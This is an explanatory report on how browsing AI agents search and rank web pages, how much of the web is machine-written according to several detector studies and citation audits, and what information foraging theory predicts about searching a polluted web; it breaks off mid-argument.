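# How web-browsing AI agents cope with a web full of machine-written pages

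## How does a browsing agent find and use web pages?

A browsing agent is a language model that issues searches, opens pages and decides what to do next before it answers a question. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude do this when they look something up, as do "deep research" products, which may spend many minutes on one report. Language models now write a growing share of the web. A synthetic page is one that a language model wrote wholly or mostly, whether its contents are true or false. An agent can therefore answer a question from text that another model wrote, or that the same model wrote earlier. The effects on the accuracy of answers, the variety of their sources and the work needed to find them depend first on how pages reach the agent.

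### One question from start to finish

*ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates an agent's search with a version of this question: which player from the 1996 NBA draft returned to the team that had drafted him and then won the league's Most Valuable Player (MVP) award two seasons in a row? The paper's wording identifies the draft by Kobe Bryant's name, so the agent starts with Bryant. It writes a line or two of reasoning and then sends the search system a string of keywords: Bryant's name, "1996 NBA draft", "MVP" and "guard".

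The search system returns a ranked list, which in the *ITER* experiments holds ten results, each with a snippet of 64 tokens (a token is a unit of text, usually a little shorter than an English word). The agent opens the page on Bryant, finds a single MVP award, in 2008, and rules him out. In its second query, it drops Bryant and adds "returned to original team". That leads to a page on Allen Iverson, who rejoined Philadelphia in 2009 but also won the award only once, in 2001. In its third query, the agent adds "point guard". It now needs a page on Steve Nash, whom Phoenix drafted in 1996, who rejoined Phoenix in 2004 and who won the award in 2005 and 2006. Once it opens such a page, it can stop searching and answer with a citation.

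Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, write this loop as two alternating steps. At step *t* the agent *A* produces a query from everything that has happened so far, and the ranker *f*, the part of the search system that orders candidate pages, returns a list:

$$q_t = A(q_u, s_0, q_0, D_0, \dots, s_t), \qquad D_t = f(q_t)$$

Here $q_u$ is the user's question, each $s$ is a passage of reasoning and each $D$ is a list of results. The agent carries the whole history forward, but the ranker receives only the latest query. Such a ranker can easily return the Bryant and Iverson pages a second time and leave Nash off the list. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured these repeats in 26,482 recorded agent runs. All ten results of the first search were new. By the third search, 6.6 of the ten were new on average, and from the eighth onward only 3.9. More than half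 of the pages an agent had opened came up again in later searches, often in first place.

Agents open few of the pages they find. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of 830 hard questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) recorded roughly 29 searches and three opened documents per question in *AgentIR*. Each search returned five excerpts of up to 512 tokens, so the agent read a good deal without opening anything. In the *ITER* experiments, which used short snippets, one agent's searches brought up 66% of the documents that held relevant evidence, and the agent opened 35%. Agents therefore judge most pages by title and snippet, which are weak evidence of what a page contains. The instructions in *Question's Gambit* (2026) warn the agent that a ranking shows which documents look relevant, and that only reading a document shows whether it holds the answer.

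The loop ends when the model writes an answer or runs out of steps. In the system described in *AgenticRAG* (2026), an agent that reaches its limit must answer with whatever it has. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation puts typical use at one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for comparisons, compared with the 29 searches of BrowseComp-Plus. Most logged search sessions are also short. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, an open search service for research. Nearly half of the sessions had one query, and 90% of the rest had ten or fewer.

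In the same logs, 54% of the new words that agents added to their next query had already appeared in text from earlier searches. This hints that pages steer a search before the agent writes any answer, though word overlap cannot prove that the agent took the words from the pages. The logs also do not record whether any answer was right. The figure fits the basketball example, where each page the agent read changed what it looked for next.

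### Searching once and searching repeatedly

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means answering a question from documents that a system fetches and places in the model's input. In the original form of RAG, a retriever fetches a fixed number of passages once, and the model writes an answer from the question and those passages. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the weaknesses of this one-shot design: irrelevant passages crowd the model's input, the model cannot stop to request missing information, and a question that joins facts from several documents may not closely match any of them.

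The basketball question is of that last type. A single search for its full wording would probably return pages about Bryant and the 1996 draft. If none of them mentioned Nash's two awards, the model would have to rely on memory or guess, whereas an agent could search again. Mishra and colleagues distinguish the two designs by control. In agentic RAG, the model itself chooses at each step whether to retrieve, reason, use another tool or stop. Some products have moved toward the agentic design. According to OpenAI's *Web search* documentation, models in its older search interface always search before responding, while in the newer one the model can choose whether to search, and reasoning models can open pages and look for text within them.

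Unlike a one-shot system, an agent that opens a bad synthetic page can search again and find a better one. But the bad page can also lead the agent to make a series of queries that a one-shot system would never have made.

In both designs, reading a page leaves the model's weights unchanged. On this basis, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, distinguish the problem from model collapse, in which generative models degrade because they train on generated text. Here, pages affect the answer when someone asks a question, and the same model may answer correctly an hour later if the search system returns different pages.

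### Three kinds of ranker

Commercial search companies do not disclose how their systems rank pages, so researchers who want to know what a ranker contributes build their own search systems, mostly from three components.

**Word matching.** The standard method is BM25, which scores a page by the query words it contains. In the form that *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten* (2025) gives, the score of document *D* for query *Q* is

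$$\sum_{t \in Q} \mathrm{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{\mathrm{TF}(t,D)\,(k_1+1)}{\mathrm{TF}(t,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{\mathrm{len}(D)}{\mathrm{avglen}}\right)}$$

IDF is larger for words that few documents contain, so "Iverson" counts for more than "player". TF is the number of times the word occurs in the document. The fraction makes each repetition add less than the one before, at a rate that $k_1$ sets, and $b$ sets the penalty for long documents. With the common values $k_1 = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$, a word that occurs once in a page of average length contributes 1.0 times its IDF. Two occurrences give 1.31, ten give 1.74, and the limit is 1.9. In a page four times the average length, a single occurrence gives 0.64. BM25 does not account for meaning, so a page on Nash that says he "rejoined the Suns" gains nothing from the query words "returned to original team".

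A ranker can order pages by embedding similarity, which is how closely each page's embedding matches the query's. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network produces from text, and the network computes the pages' embeddings in advance. Training moves a question's embedding closer to those of pages that answer it and further from those of other pages, so "rejoined" and "returned" can end up close together. *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the approach to Dense Passage Retrieval, a system that was trained on question–answer pairs and beat BM25 at answering open-domain questions.

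**Reranking by a language model.** BM25 and embedding rankers use little enough compute to score a whole collection. A reranker takes only the best candidates, perhaps the top 20 or 50, and reorders them with a larger model that processes the query together with each candidate's text. The reranker monoT5 outputs "true" or "false" for each candidate, and the probability of "true" becomes the score. Other rerankers process the whole list at once and output a new order. Many systems combine all three methods. For example, the pipeline in *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) merges BM25 and embedding results into one pool and then reranks it.

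The ranker affects both how often an agent answers correctly and how many searches it needs. Two groups tested this on BrowseComp-Plus by changing only the ranker.

| Ranking method | Chen, Ma and colleagues: whole documents | Meng and colleagues: passages of up to 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 37% correct, 31 searches | 57% correct, 31 searches |
| Embeddings | 50% correct, 29 searches | 42% correct, 38 searches |
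| Embeddings, then reranker | 54% correct, 28 searches | 56% correct, 33 searches |
| BM25, then reranker | not tested | 69% correct, 28 searches |

The groups used different agents and embedding models, so results can be compared only within a column. Reranking helped in both, but the groups' BM25 results disagree, probably because of document length. Meng and colleagues found that the usual settings penalise long documents too little. Raising both $k_1$ and $b$ increased BM25's accuracy on whole documents from 26% to 51%, although they chose the new settings using the test questions, which inflates the result. They also note that agents write queries as keywords and quoted phrases, which suits word matching. Whether any of these rankers places machine-written text above human text with the same meaning, a tendency called source bias, is a separate question.

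### Where to count synthetic pages

Yu and colleagues measure the fraction of pages that are synthetic at three points. The pool share is the fraction among all pages available to the search system. The exposure share is the fraction among the top results, in their case the top ten. The citation share is the fraction among the pages the answer cites.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the search system holds 400 pages relevant to the basketball question's third query, and language models wrote 120 of them. The pool share is then 30%. If six of the ten results on the list are synthetic, the exposure share is 60%, twice the pool share, and the ranker accounts for the difference. If the answer names Nash and cites two pages, one of them synthetic, the citation share is 50%. The agent accounts for the drop from 60% to 50%, since it chose what to open and what to cite.

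Yu and colleagues built their own pool, starting with ten web pages per question and adding up to twenty synthetic ones, so they could measure the pool share exactly. Nobody can list every relevant page on the live web, so the pool share there is an estimate from samples. The other two shares are easier to observe. OpenAI's search tool can return the addresses of all the pages the model consulted as well as those it cited, and OpenAI notes that the list of consulted pages is often longer.

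Repeated searches complicate the count. If one synthetic page appears in eight successive lists, an auditor can count it once or eight times, and repeats are common enough for the choice to matter. Some listed results may also never reach the model, because in recent versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can write code that discards irrelevant results before they enter its input. The citation share has the opposite weakness, because it misses pages that influenced the search but were not cited. For example, the answer about Nash would probably not cite the Iverson page, though that page led to the third query.

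### Machine-written, false and planted pages

None of the three shares measures how many pages are false. "Machine-written" describes how a page was produced, "false" describes its contents, and "planted" means that someone published it to deceive readers or the agents that search on their behalf.

Suppose a content farm, a site that mass-produces articles to attract search traffic, has a model write a short biography of Nash, and every date is right. The page is machine-written but true, and nobody meant to mislead. If a fan writes from memory that Iverson won back-to-back MVP awards, the page is false, though no machine wrote it and the fan had no bad intent. An agent that opened it at the second step might well have stopped there with the wrong player. If a dealer who stocks Iverson trading cards knowingly makes the same false claim, the page is planted.

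These categories can overlap. If the dealer has a model write the page, it is machine-written, false and planted. If the content farm's model confuses two players and the owner publishes the page without reading it, the page is machine-written and false but not planted. A planted page can also mislead without containing a false sentence, for example if the dealer lists Iverson's successes and leaves out everyone else's.

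Test pages built by Yu and colleagues show that "machine-written" is a poor proxy for "false". They took 1,000 questions with known answers and had a language model check pages against them. The judge rated 52% of the pages that Google returned correct. To imitate a content farm, they had a small model combine several of those pages into new articles and work in the rarer keywords, which BM25 weights most heavily. The judge rated 67% of these articles correct. To imitate abuse, they had a model draft articles without the original pages and then replace facts with plausible wrong ones, and the judge still rated 38% of these correct. The 52% needs some care because the judge probably failed pages that left out the answer along with pages that got it wrong, and some of the original pages, which came from live search results, may themselves be machine-written.

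The test in *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaces the search engine with a model that writes a document for each query, so every document is machine-written, including the correct ones. The experimenters separately control how often a document looks trustworthy, is relevant and is factually right. An accurate document can therefore carry the address of a known fake-news site, and a false one can look like a reference work. When three people checked a sample of 50 documents, their judgments matched the intended label 96% of the time for apparent trustworthiness and 86% for factual accuracy. Some of the errors were obvious to readers who knew the topic but plausible to others.

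## How much of what agents read is machine-written?

To estimate how much of the live web is machine-written, researchers run samples of pages through a detector, a program that judges from the wording whether a language model wrote the text. Six groups have published such estimates since 2025, ranging from 7% to 74%. The estimates differ mostly because the groups counted different things.

### Six counts of the web

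In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies a large part of the public web about once a month. They drew 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, and scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (machine) with Open Pangram, a freely available detector from Pangram. They counted pages that scored 0.2 or higher, which includes pages that a person wrote and a model heavily edited. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages met that threshold.

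Many pages in a snapshot are older than ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November 2022. Among pages with a later publication date, the share was 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and the Pew Research Center notes that these are not a random subset of the web.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues from Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive sampled addresses that the archive had first captured in each month from August 2022 to May 2025, with at most one page per site. They ran the longest paragraph of each English page through Pangram's commercial detector. By mid-2025, the detector labelled about 35% of new websites as machine-generated or machine-assisted, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT. The match with Pew's 35% is partly coincidental, because Pew's figure averages over nearly four years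 of pages and this one covers a few months.

Graphite, a digital marketing agency, looked only at articles and listicles. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, it sampled 55,400 of them from Common Crawl, all in English and at least 100 words long, and ran them through three commercial detectors. It counted an article if most of the text was classified as machine-written or machine-assisted. Such articles made up 35.9% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and their share has stayed near half since early 2025.

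In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) classified whole websites. They scored 15 pages from each of 117,069 sites in Common Crawl with Binoculars, a free detector that measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. They then judged from the spread of the scores whether a model had written most of the site. They classified 7.3% of the sites as mostly machine-written. The share was 2.0% among sites that first appeared in Common Crawl in the second half of 2022, and 20.9% among those that first appeared from January to July 2026.

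In the largest and most recent count, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) scored 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, then corrected the totals for the detectors' errors. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The highest figure comes from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, which found some machine-written text in 74% of 900,000 new pages. Ong (2025) cites this count in *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing*.

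| Source | Pages or sites in the count | Detector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Govindan | Sites of any age, 2020 to July 2026 | Binoculars | 7.3% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
| He and Govindan | Sites new in January–July 2026 | Binoculars | 20.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected | 24% |
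| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | 35% |
| Axios, on Graphite | New English articles and listicles since early 2025 | Pangram, GPTZero, Copyleaks | about 50% |
| Ong | New pages with any machine-written text, 2025 | Ahrefs' own | 74% |

### Why the counts differ

Much of the spread comes from the age of the pages counted. A snapshot of the web includes pages built up over decades, while a count of new pages covers only recent additions. Pew's 10% and 35% come from the same snapshot, and old pages account for the difference between them. The relevant figure for an agent depends on the question. Many pages about the 1996 NBA draft are older than ChatGPT, whereas a search for this year's best running shoes returns mostly recent ones.

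The share of machine-written text also varies by kind of page. Graphite's figure of half covers articles and listicles, which content farms mass-produce, so it is weak evidence about product listings or government forms. In Pew's 2026 samples, 9.4% of .com pages showed signs of machine authorship, against 4.6% on .org, 1.0% on .edu and 0.8% on .gov. Visokay and colleagues found the same ordering at higher levels, with 29.5% on .com and about 6% on .edu and .gov. They also sorted sites by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a site. Machine text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the highest-ranked group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the lowest-ranked group, which includes dog-walking services and hair salons.

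The last big difference among the counts is whether they include pages that a model helped write. A model wrote all the text on only 2.5% of Ahrefs' 900,000 new pages, while 71.7% mixed human and machine text. Most of the other counts also include pages that a model edited, so the share of synthetic pages in the strict sense must be lower than most of these figures.

### Are the new pages less accurate?

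Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether accuracy fell as the machine-written share rose. They had a language model extract up to five checkable claims, such as dates and statistics, from each sampled page. Fifty people then searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, disputed or impossible to settle. Months with more machine-written text did not have more refuted claims. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.19) and not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Most of the US adults the team surveyed had expected accuracy to fall.

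The test found no sign of a large rise in false claims, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one. Each checker judged claims from five articles, so the test covered at most 250 articles, or about eight per monthly sample. It also compared months with one another, so it does not directly show whether a machine-written page is more likely to be wrong than a human-written page of the same date.

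In the same samples, though, pages with machine text were closer to one another in meaning than human pages were (average similarity of 0.070 against 0.053), and pages were more similar overall in months with more machine text. Ten search results on a subject could therefore offer fewer distinct views than they once did, even if all ten were accurate.

### What AI search cites

He and Govindan also measured something close to an exposure share by sending Bing 10,000 how-to questions, all wikiHow article titles, between February and August 2025. Of the 18,169 sites in the results that had enough text to classify, 13.6% were machine-dominated. For 44% of the questions, at least one such site appeared in the top ten.

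In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) of Northwestern University measured the citation share of four chatbots: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They assembled 712 English questions that people had put to other AI systems, 280 on the environment, 257 on health and 175 on politics. They left out questions specific to countries other than the United States. A script entered each question on each chatbot's public website and recorded every source cited in the answer.

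The 2,848 answers cited 26,266 different pages. The script could extract text from 19,154 of them. The rest included PDF files, videos and pages that had gone offline. Pangram rated 3,056 (16%) of the readable pages as likely or highly likely to be machine-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos left out another 283 pages that Pangram rated "possibly AI".

| Engine | Pages cited | Machine-written | Published share |
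|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 6,007 | 1,614 | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 5,168 | 782 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 5,636 | 472 | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 10,453 | 765 | 7.3% |

These shares are not directly comparable with the overall 16%. ChatGPT's 7.3% is its 765 machine-written pages divided by all the pages it cited, including pages the script could not read. If 73% of ChatGPT's pages were readable, as in the full set, its share among readable pages would be about 10%. The other three published shares are also close to what you get by dividing by all cited pages, so they are probably too low as well. The ranking of the engines is more reliable than the exact figures, and Copilot's lead is large enough that correcting the shares would not remove it.

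In Allaham and Diakopoulos's topic results, health has the highest share of machine-written sources, at 16.3% (1,408 of 8,640), followed by the environment at 13.3% and politics at 11.0% (592 of 5,375). This contradicts their statement that answers about the environment had the highest proportion. The environment does have the most machine-written pages, at 1,633, but it also has far more citations than the other topics. All three shares are approximate, because the page counts add up to 3,633, more than the 3,056 distinct pages, so some pages count more than once, and the denominators again include unreadable pages.

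Most of the machine-written sources came from sites that the engines rarely cite. The 25 most cited sites, led by Wikipedia and the medical archive PubMed Central, received 23.8% of all citations. Allaham and Diakopoulos report that these sites supplied 2.9% of the machine-written pages, but their own site-by-site counts imply at least 4.3%, which is still small. Pangram flagged 15 of 1,180 Wikipedia pages, but all 62 pages from iere.org, an environmental site, and all 41 from biologyinsights.com. Two-thirds of the sites with any machine-written source had only one, so a list of bad sites would miss much of the material.

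Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* reports a much higher figure for ChatGPT. The agency collected the pages that ChatGPT cited for about 1,000 questions and, using GPTZero's labels, counted 38.9% as machine-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Subject matter explains part of the gap with the 7.3% figure. Most of the questions were requests to compare named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and marketers compete to appear in the answers. In January the share was 41.1% for those questions and 20.6% for broader ones, such as how to improve one's personal branding. Graphite's totals are also higher because they include pages that GPTZero labelled "Mixed". An agent shopping for its user probably reads several times as much machine-written text as one looking up a law.

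### Does Google's summary favour machine-written pages?

Two audits have examined Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied queries on what Google calls "Your Money or Your Life" subjects, which can affect a person's health, finances or safety. The summaries cited machine-written pages more often than human-written ones, even after the team controlled for rank. Most of the difference came from cited pages outside the retrieved results, and a preference for machine-written pages among equally ranked results cannot easily explain those citations.

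Ong examined about 500,000 pages from the top three citations of one million AI Overviews. A model had written all of the text on 3.6% of them, compared with 2.5% of the new pages in Ahrefs' earlier count. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the cited pages were not all new. The share of machine text on a page had almost no correlation with its position among the citations (0.017). Google therefore does not appear to order its citations by how much of a page a model wrote, though the pages it cites may still contain more machine text than the web as a whole.

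Several of these numbers come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Ahrefs sells the detector that Ong used, and Jonathan Gillham, one of Kakimov's co-authors, founded Originality.ai, which sells another. Firms that sell detectors benefit when machine-written text looks common and hard to spot. Graphite sells marketing services and runs a tool that tracks the questions people put to chatbots, so it also benefits from attention to AI search. However, its two findings point to different conclusions, and one of them, a plateau in new articles, is not very alarming. The Northwestern audit isn't tied to a product and is the better guide for the three subjects it covers.

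### How detectors err

Every figure so far depends on software that makes two kinds of mistake: it can miss machine text, and it can raise a false alarm on human text. If a detector catches a fraction *s* of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a fraction *a* of human ones, the flagged share *f* and the true share *p* are related by

$$f = s\,p + a\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{f-a}{s-a}$$

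Allaham and Diakopoulos estimated both errors. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts from before ChatGPT and 200 texts that they generated with recent models. They then tested 105 articles from seven news and lifestyle sites that journalists had identified as machine-written. Pangram missed 33 of them, or 31%, and GPTZero missed 32. The two detectors disagreed on 19 articles. Correcting for Pangram's errors, with *a* at zero and *s* at 0.69, raises the measured 16% of cited sources to about 23%. That is the upper end of a range, because some of the articles Pangram missed may have had human authors.

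Bestvater and colleagues at Pew and Visokay and colleagues used the same archive and the same detector one month apart, yet for English pages Pew reports 10% and Visokay and colleagues report 33%. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which were almost certainly written by humans. With that false-alarm rate and the 72% detection rate that Visokay and colleagues measured on one benchmark, the same formula raises Pew's 10% only to about 13%.

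Much of the remaining gap between the two estimates may come from the choice of pages. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which are 58% of all pages in the archive. If the others contained no machine-written text, their 33% would correspond to about 19% of all English pages. They also used a looser cut-off for classifying pages as machine-written, which flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, so they probably caught more real machine text than Pew did. The higher estimate is more relevant to agents, which look for pages with something to read.

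That estimate is less certain than its published range, 22.9% to 24.4%, suggests. The second detector, Binoculars, was barely better than chance at telling machine-written web pages from human ones, so the English figure rests mainly on Open Pangram. The detection rate was measured on labelled text, some of it from 2023 models, and nobody knows how well it applies to web pages from 2026. In languages other than English, the detector caught only 36% of machine text in tests, so each extra percentage point in the flagged share adds nearly three points to the estimate for those languages.

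Free detectors work much worse on sites built with newer models. In September 2026 the website company Wix overhauled its AI site builder, and He and Govindan generated 67 sites with it. Their method had missed only about 2% of the older Wix sites, but it missed all of the new ones. It also missed every site they built with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. Pangram's paid detector identified every new Wix site, but running it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. He and Govindan therefore treat the machine-written shares they report as minimums.

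Detectors sometimes flag human-written pages as machine-written. He and Govindan's method flagged a site that hosts the Bible, because that text appears so often in language models' training data that the models find every sentence predictable. Visokay and colleagues found that false alarms clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates trigger the detector. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5% of older pages that mixed English with another language. An agent that used a detector to filter its results would make the same errors.

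Pew, Dolezal and colleagues, Visokay and colleagues and the Northwestern audit all rely mainly on detectors from Pangram, so where their results agree, they may partly share the same errors. Pangram sells the commercial version of its detector and paid for Dolezal and colleagues' use of it after they had chosen it.

### Will the share keep rising?

Graphite's plateau seems to conflict with the figures from Visokay and colleagues. If machine-written articles stay at half of all new articles, their share of all existing articles will still grow for years as new pages accumulate, but the growth should slow as that share approaches half. Visokay and colleagues found that growth had sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then. Among English-only pages, the rate rose from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year.

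Both findings can be right if the recent growth lies outside dated articles. Graphite's sample leaves out shop pages, service descriptions and anything without a publication date. Visokay and colleagues trace 79% of the rise since late 2021 to the two least-linked groups of sites, which are largely small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. Owners may also be switching existing sites to machine text. A study by He and Govindan compared older and newer pages on 34,172 sites. On 14% of the sites, pages from after ChatGPT's release scored as clearly more machine-like, compared with 1% when the dates were shuffled at random. A detector that misses text from the newest models could also produce a false plateau, though the commercial detectors Graphite used are less prone to this than the free ones.

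AI search could also raise the machine-written share by reducing the income that pays for original pages. *AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models this process. When a chatbot answers a question directly, fewer people visit the pages behind the answer, and those visits finance the publishers. The company that runs the chatbot bears only part of the cost if those publishers later stop producing, so it sends them too few visitors. Below a certain level of traffic, information that is expensive to produce no longer earns enough to be replaced. In the model, this can happen even when the content is truthful, the answers are accurate and the users are rational.

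Chan adds a second feedback loop. Ordinary search engines also use visits to individual pages to help tell good sources from bad, so when visits fall, search gets worse and more people turn to AI answers. The paper's remedies include royalties to make up for the lost visitors and audits of where information comes from.

The model shows that such a decline is possible but does not estimate how fast it would go. It also covers the supply of costly original information, so the effect on the machine-written share depends on how cheap pages fare under the same pressure. They would lose income too. He and Govindan found that 80% of machine-dominated sites had a clear financial motive, against 60% of other sites, and that they relied more on one-time visitors than on subscribers or regular readers. Chatbot answers replace those one-time visits. But such sites cost very little to run. In He and Govindan's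 data, 18 of them share one advertising account and hold more than 290,000 posts between them. An owner like that can keep publishing on an income that would not pay for a single reporter. If such sites kept going while original information declined, the machine-written share would rise even if the number of machine-written pages stopped growing.

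## What does information foraging theory predict about searching a polluted web?

If machine-written pages keep accumulating, an agent may learn less from each token it uses for searching. Information foraging theory describes how a searcher should respond. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, then at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, adapted it from optimal foraging theory in biology, which describes how an animal should divide its time to take in the most energy. In *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (1995), they replaced energy with useful information and assumed that people adapt their searching to gain as much of it as they can for the effort.

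Here, a page is useless if it brings the agent no closer to an answer, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The share of useless pages can therefore differ from the share of machine-written pages.

### When to leave a patch

An information patch is a cluster of pages, such as a results list or a site, that a searcher works through before moving on. Pirolli and Card's example was Scatter/Gather, a program that grouped a large document collection into about ten clusters. A user opened a cluster, scrolled through the titles and saved the relevant ones. When relevant titles appeared in random positions, the user found them at a steady rate to the end of the cluster. If the program had sorted the titles by relevance, the user would have found most of the relevant ones early, and at some point would have done better to open another cluster.

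The biologist Eric Charnov solved the animal's version of this problem in 1976. Suppose that reaching a patch costs *T*, and that a forager who stays for a time *t* gains *G(t)* there. Over many similar patches, the rate of gain is

$$R(t) = \frac{G(t)}{T+t}$$

The best stay is the one at which this rate stops rising, so its derivative is zero:

$$\frac{G'(t)\,(T+t) - G(t)}{(T+t)^2} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad G'(t) = \frac{G(t)}{T+t}$$

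The left side of the last equation is the forager's current rate of gain, and the right side is its average rate, which also counts the trip to the patch. The forager should leave when its current rate falls to the average. Biologists call this the marginal value theorem. *MVT Explorer* (Pavlic, 2026) describes the average rate as an opportunity cost, because each extra moment in a patch has to yield at least what the forager could gain elsewhere.

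For a browsing agent, *T* is the cost of writing a query and receiving a list of results, and *t* is the amount it then reads from that list. As an illustration with invented numbers, measure both in thousands of tokens, set *T* to 2, and let the gain be

$$G(t) = 1 - e^{-rt}$$

The list then holds one unit of information, and each thousand tokens of reading yields a fixed fraction of whatever remains. With *r* = 0.5, the fraction is 39%. The leaving condition becomes

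$$e^{rt} = 1 + r\,(T+t)$$

and its solution is *t* = 2.29. The agent should read about 2,290 tokens, by which point it has 68% of what the list can offer, and then search again. Its average gain is 0.159 units per thousand tokens.

### How pollution changes the best stay

If every list on the web becomes half as informative, *G* and *G'* both halve. The factor cancels from the leaving condition, so the best stay is still 2.29, but the rate of gain falls by half, to 0.079. An agent should therefore search as it did before and expect to take twice as long to learn the same amount.

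If the lists are as good as ever but the agent needs two queries to find one worth reading, *T* doubles to 4 and the best stay lengthens to 3.01. A higher *T* lengthens the best stay for any gain curve that flattens over time, because it lowers the average rate and the forager has to stay longer before its current rate falls that far. Coding Horror's *Designing for Informavores, or, Why Users Behave Like Animals Online* quotes the web usability expert Jakob Nielsen applying this reasoning in the opposite direction. He argued that as search engines improved and good sites became easier to find, people would leave any one site sooner.

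Pollution can also make the results repeat one another. Pirolli and Card named redundancy as one reason for diminishing returns, and pages with machine text tend to be closer to one another in meaning than human pages are. Suppose the first page on a list gives as much information as before, but the whole list holds half as much because later pages restate earlier ones. In the formula, the curve's height halves and *r* doubles to 1, which leaves the initial rate of gain unchanged. Halving the height has no effect on the predicted stay, but doubling *r* shortens it from 2.29 to 1.51.

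| Condition of the web | Best stay (thousand tokens) | Gain per thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.29 | 0.159 |
| Every list half as informative | 2.29 | 0.079 |
| Good lists cost twice as much to reach | 3.01 | 0.111 |
| Lists repeat themselves | 1.51 | 0.111 |

With these numbers, repetitive lists and hard-to-reach lists each lower the rate of gain by 30%, but they call for opposite responses. An agent that notices only that it is learning less per token cannot tell whether to read further down each list or give up sooner, because the right choice depends on why its gains have fallen.

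Repetition between lists, unlike repetition within one, should keep the agent on the current list longer. If the next list will mostly contain pages the agent has already seen, moving on gains little, much as if *T* had risen. In the agent runs described earlier, only about four in ten results were new from the eighth search onward. Pollution that damages the ranking should also lengthen the stay. When good pages no longer come first, the gain curve straightens, and if it is perfectly straight, the agent should read to the end of the list.

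In this example, though, an agent that gets the timing somewhat wrong loses little. If it kept reading 2,290 tokens per list after *T* had doubled, its rate of gain would be only 2% below the best possible. If it did so after the lists had become repetitive, its rate would be 6% below.

Animal studies support the directions of these predictions more than their sizes. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, reports that he and John Krebs reviewed 125 studies of foraging and found only 11 clear quantitative matches, although about 64% of the studies had not set out to test exact numbers. The prediction that animals stay longer when patches are further apart held almost everywhere biologists had looked. Stephens also points out that the theorem gives a condition that the best length of stay satisfies, not a procedure for an animal to follow. A forager does not need to measure its rate of gain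 from moment to moment, as long as its habits lead it to leave at about the right time.

### Which pages to open

Charnov's theorem covers how long to stay. A second part of the theory, the diet model, covers which items to take. Let a page of type *i* give a gain of $e_i$ and cost $h_i$ to read, and let the agent meet $\lambda_i$ such pages per unit of searching. If it reads only the good pages, type 1, its rate of gain is

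$$R_1 = \frac{\lambda_1 e_1}{1 + \lambda_1 h_1}$$

If it also reads the poor pages, type 2, the rate becomes

$$R_{12} = \frac{\lambda_1 e_1 + \lambda_2 e_2}{1 + \lambda_1 h_1 + \lambda_2 h_2}$$

The second rate is higher exactly when $e_2/h_2 > R_1$. This condition does not depend on $\lambda_2$, the number of poor pages, so a type of page that is worth skipping stays worth skipping however common it becomes. Pirolli and Card compare this to junk mail. If you have better things to read, the amount of junk mail you receive doesn't affect whether you should open it.

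This implies that a flood of poor pages should not by itself change what an agent reads, which is encouraging. But this prediction depends on several assumptions that Stephens lists, and two of them fit browsing agents badly.

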